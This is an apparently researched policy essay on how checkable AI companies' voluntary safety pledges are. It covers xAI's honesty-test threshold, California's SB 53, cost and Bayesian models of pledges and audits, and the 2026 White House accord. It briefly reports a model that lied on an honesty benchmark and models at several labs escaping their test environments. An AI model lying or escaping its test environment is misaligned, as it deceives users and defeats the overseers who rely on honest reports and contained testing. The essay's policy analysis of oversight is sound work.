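Precise promises expose companies to criticism. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI had only promised to take honesty into account, nobody could have caught the discrepancy. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the episode caused xAI only some embarrassment. A similar breach today could bring a penalty, and that risk might persuade a company either to comply with its limit or to delete it.

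The law limits how much a company can protect itself by being vague. SB 53 requires a company's framework to address certain subjects, so the company can't avoid liability by leaving them out. Vague reassurances can also break deception law if they mislead people, as California alleges OpenAI's descriptions of its testing did. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be legally misleading, but a company that wants credit for monitoring its models has to say that it monitors them, and that claim can be misleading if it's false.

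Changes to frameworks since SB 53 took effect do not settle whether legal liability leads companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 revision mostly weakened its commitments while Meta's did not, and Anthropic cited competitors, not liability, as the reason for its main change. A better test would compare how the wording changes at companies above and below the $500 million threshold, since only the larger ones have to publish and follow a framework. That comparison would still be rough because few companies develop frontier models.

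## How far to believe a voluntary pledge, and how to make it checkable

A company that risks a penalty for breaking its own safety policy can either follow the policy or delete the clause that exposes it to the penalty. Better detection discourages secret breaches, but it may lead the company to weaken the policy instead of following it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when that happens.

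### Keep, breach or rewrite

Suppose a company has made a safety pledge that has become inconvenient. It can keep the pledge at a cost of c, such as the revenue it loses by delaying a model. It can also breach the pledge quietly. If outsiders have a chance q of finding out, and the company loses L when they do, a breach costs on average:

q × L

The company can also openly rewrite the pledge, in which case criticism and lost trust do it harm of size R. In the model, the company picks the option that harms it least. In the table, c is always 10 and L is always 40.

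| Chance of detection (q) | Cost of rewriting (R) | Cost of keeping | Average cost of a breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | Breaches |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 20 | Rewrites |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | Keeps the pledge |
| 0.1 | 15 | 10 | 4 | Breaches |

When the probability of detection rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the company stops breaching the pledge, but it rewrites the pledge instead of keeping it, because rewriting costs 6 and keeping costs 10. The company keeps the pledge only when rewriting costs more than keeping, as it does when R, the cost of rewriting, rises to 15.

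With R at 6, the company switches from breaching its pledge to rewriting it when q reaches 6 ÷ 40, or 0.15. Improving detection beyond that point changes nothing. A heavier penalty has the same limit. If q stays at 0.1 and L rises from 40 to 200, the expected cost of a breach is again 20 and the company again rewrites. Better detection alone may therefore lead companies to rewrite their pledges instead of breaching them, which gives the public a more accurate policy but doesn't make the companies' models safer.

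Making a pledge expensive to revise isn't enough by itself either. In the last row of the table, rewriting costs 15, but the company has no reason to rewrite a pledge it can safely ignore.

AI developers seem able to rewrite their pledges with few consequences, since Zhu found that readers of companies' own accounts would miss most of the weakened commitments. Rewriting was harder for Politico, because its AI rules were in a union contract that management could not change alone.

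The model leaves out that some executives sincerely want to keep a promise and would do so even when breaking it would benefit the company. It also leaves out staff, who may have joined because of the pledge and whose anger or resignations could make both breaching and rewriting it more damaging. Finally, it doesn't account for accidental breaches. Anthropic left its filters off on contractor platforms by mistake, so a higher penalty would have helped only if it had led the company to check more carefully.

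If pledges are very hard to revise, cautious lawyers will advise companies to make vague ones or none at all. Some pledges also deserve to be revised. Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally was a mistake, in which case forcing the company to keep it would have done harm. A sensible aim is to keep revision possible but make it slow and visible.

### How much a report or an audit should change a reader's mind

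Suppose a company has promised to run a certain safety test before each release. A reader thinks there is a 70% chance that it keeps the promise, based on what they know about the company and the test's cost. The company then publicly reports that it ran the test.

That report is some evidence, but a company that skipped the test might publish one too. Say that a company that kept the promise would publish such a report 90% of the time, and one that broke it 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

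(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.63 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 78%

The report has raised the reader's confidence by only eight points. Now suppose that an independent auditor checks instead and finds nothing wrong. If a company that kept the promise passes 95% of the time, and one that broke it passes 20% of the time, the result is:

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 92%

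These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a company that kept its promise is to produce it than one that didn't. An audit is stronger evidence than a company's own report mainly because a company that broke its promise is less likely to pass an audit than to report that it complied. Two further examples in the table, also starting from 70%, show how that advantage can change.

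| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the company kept the promise | Chance if it broke the promise | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports that it complied | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| The same report, from a company that usually admits its failures | 90% | 30% | 88% |
| A clean audit by an independent auditor | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| A clean audit of records that the company picked | 95% | 60% | 79% |

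If a company chooses which records an auditor sees, a clean audit is hardly better evidence than the company's own word. A company that regularly publishes its own lapses makes its other reports more believable, which is a reason not to punish a disclosed lapse more harshly than it deserves.

On the same assumptions, if a company doesn't publish a report that readers expected, their confidence that it is keeping its pledge should fall from 70% to about 37%. The fall should be much smaller for promises about protecting model weights, because even companies that keep those promises have good reasons to say little.

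The starting figure deserves as much thought as the evidence. The cases from other industries are a reason to start lower when a promise is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. From 30%, the company's report raises confidence only to 39%, and the clean audit raises it to 67%. An audit also provides no evidence about what it did not cover. METR's 2025 review, for example, did not cover Anthropic's missing filters.

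### Six properties of a checkable pledge

A pledge is easier to check, and harder to abandon quietly, if it has six properties:

- It names a specific act. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a named test, so outsiders noticed when one did.
- It has a deadline. Google could deny that its Gemini model card was late partly because its commitments set no number of days.
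- It names the record that will show whether the company complied. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to one kind of research but promised no accounts of how it used that power.
- Someone outside the company checks the record. Chemical companies assessed their own progress under Responsible Care, and for years the programme required nobody else to look.
- The company gives notice before revising the pledge and lists every clause it will weaken.
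- It states what happens if the company fails.

Wang and colleagues had already asked for specific goals and for evidence that would show when a company had met them, but under the model these seem to be only part of the answer. A specific act, a deadline, a record and an outside checker all make a breach more likely to be detected. The stated consequence makes a breach worse for the company, and advance notice makes the pledge harder to rewrite, because staff, customers and legislators have time to object. A pledge with everything except notice could put the company in the second row of the table, where it rewrites the pledge because it would very likely be caught breaking it.

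### Rewriting the red-teaming pledge

In the first of the White House commitments of July 2023, companies pledged "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas including misuse, biology and cybersecurity. The commitment did not require them to publish the results. It also set no minimum amount of testing, so an afternoon of testing by two outsiders would arguably have satisfied it.

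Short or opaque testing could easily meet this standard. In a review of the commitments' first year, Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

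A checkable version might read:

> Before we release a new model to the public, even as a preview, two outside teams will each spend at least 200 hours trying to make it help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, using methods they choose. On the day of release we will publish each team's name, hours, methods and findings in the system card, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. An independent auditor with access to the test logs will report publicly within 60 days on whether we did this. We will give 90 days' public notice of any change to this pledge and list every clause it weakens. No change will apply to a model we have already begun to test. If we miss a step, we will accept no new customers for the model until we complete it.

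The numbers are placeholders, and a company might reasonably want exceptions for minor updates. But two people with the system card and the auditor's report would probably agree on whether the company had complied, which they could not do with the original.

The new version still does not guarantee good testing. The company could choose mediocre testers, or both teams could spend their 200 hours and miss a dangerous ability. The more precisely a pledge defines compliance, the more a company may focus on meeting the definition instead of the pledge's purpose, as Wijen warned about sustainability standards. Letting the teams choose their methods reduces this risk somewhat. Publishing their findings lets other experts judge the quality of the tests.

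### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new term.

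The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It describes four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess whether the controls are working. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and oversee the response.

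The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" but committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

The clause about hacking responded to a real problem, or at least closely matched one. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The promise to "empower" an internal team also relates to a reported failure. Duball writes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. A company can have an internal safety team and still overrule it, as many interviewees in the earlier studies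 of ethics staff described, and the accord does not specify what powers the team should have.

The accord had no deadlines when it was signed. On 3 December the six companies and the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on several. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

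| Property | The accord as signed | After the December agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Specific act | Hiring an auditor is specific; having "robust" controls is not | Adds a roadmap and minimum internal standards |
| Deadline | None | Two dates, but none for completing an audit |
| Named record | Reports to the board committee | Adds an announced roadmap, but no published audit report |
| Outside checker | An auditor or evaluator, with no definition of "independent" | No change |
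| Notice before revision | None | None |
| Stated consequence | None | None |

The December agreement is an improvement. Six companies each made five commitments, and 18 of the 30 fall due on 31 December. Outsiders should be able to check at least the roadmaps and, if the companies name them, the auditors. It is harder to hold companies to the six board meetings, because a company that promised only to aim for a meeting can miss it without breaking its word.

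Hiring an auditor is weak evidence of a serious audit, because a company that wants a friendly report will have signed a contract by the end of the year, just like one that wants a thorough inspection. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

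Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the criticism is sound. Desai gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. The same firm might have helped design the controls. A company can also easily narrow an audit's scope instead of rewriting its pledge, since the accord does not require it to publish the scope and outsiders may never learn that it changed.

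It is also unclear who would act if a company ignored the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rival developers know enough to spot a weak safeguard, but they may not want to criticise a practice they share.

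The government could play the part that the nuclear regulator played for the plant operators' institute. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning doesn't specify what a company would lose by missing a deadline.

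Consumer protection law offers a more indirect route. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If a signatory falsely told customers that independent auditors had approved its controls, the agency could treat this as deception. It would be harder for the agency to act against a company that did nothing and made no such claim.

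With modest additions, the accord would meet much more of the checklist. Each company could publish its auditor's name, fees and conflicts of interest, and the scope of the audit, by 31 January. The auditor could publish a summary of its findings by a fixed date in 2027, without needing the company's approval. Companies could promise 90 days' notice before they narrow the scope or leave the accord. They could also agree that if they miss a date, they will delay their next model until they have caught up. Signatories would probably resist the delay most, because it is the only addition that could significantly hurt their business.

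### What checking costs

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. In 2023 signatories promised to protect their unreleased model weights, which the administration called "the most essential part of an AI system", according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*. Every auditor with access to a company's systems is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and METR has already had two security incidents. Training methods are also valuable trade secrets, and a company may worry that an auditor who works for several developers will carry ideas between them, even unintentionally.

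At the signing, Trump also objected that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But an auditor can check many promises without access to the weights. A service's configuration and logs would show whether a filter was running, and dated records may be enough to check a promise about testing.

An auditor can often report whether a company kept a pledge without publishing the confidential data. If a company has promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, the auditor could examine the full accounts on the company's premises and publish only whether the share reached 20%. Competitors would learn nothing about the company's total computing power. The public would have to trust the auditor, so rules on the auditor's independence matter more when the published report contains less evidence. The company would also have to define "safety research" in advance, or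 the auditor would have to define it afterwards.

Audits also take staff time, and a written finding could help someone who sues the company. In the model, these burdens raise the cost of keeping the pledge. Suppose R is 15 and detection is good, so the company keeps its pledge at a cost of 10. If audits add 6, keeping the pledge costs 16, which is more than R, and the company will rewrite it. Checking every record of every AI model could therefore be counterproductive. Unannounced checks of a random sample would cost less, and a company still couldn't safely falsify records because it wouldn't know which ones the auditor would pick.

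Audits also cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. Avani Desai wants expectations to match the risks, so that assurance does not become too expensive for small firms. That seems right for most of them, but a small company that builds a very dangerous model should not escape scrutiny just because it has few customers.

### Whether voluntary pledges are worth having

The most obvious argument for voluntary pledges is that companies can make them quickly. The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, and six companies had signed an accord by the end of September. Congress is still at an impasse. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. A pledge can also cover a problem that no existing law anticipated, and companies can correct it quickly if it works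 badly.

Supporters also argue that pledges let policymakers see prototypes of rules before making them compulsory, as several people told Transformer in 2024. Safety frameworks fit this argument, because companies wrote them voluntarily before California's SB 53 made them compulsory. The bill would have been harder to draft if no framework had existed.

The case against voluntary pledges is that they win companies approval before the companies have done anything, and so weaken the pressure for a law. Fergusson told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the harm.

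The disagreement depends largely on whether pledges lead to laws or replace them, and the record is mixed. California, New York and Illinois passed laws after companies made voluntary commitments, while Congress passed none. Nobody can know what each would have done without the pledges. Chris Painter of METR took a middle position in 2024, saying the world could not rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

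The argument from learning also depends on the quality of the records companies publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government and leading AI companies met in August 2026 about a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and that the government kept the framework's text private. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether companies keep the pledge, and state legislators can't copy the parts that work.

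The accord's auditors could provide a better test. If companies hire them on time, they will have a year to practise before Illinois starts to require independent audits in 2028. If that year's results were published rather than sent only to the companies' boards, they would show Illinois which checks found problems and how much those checks cost.
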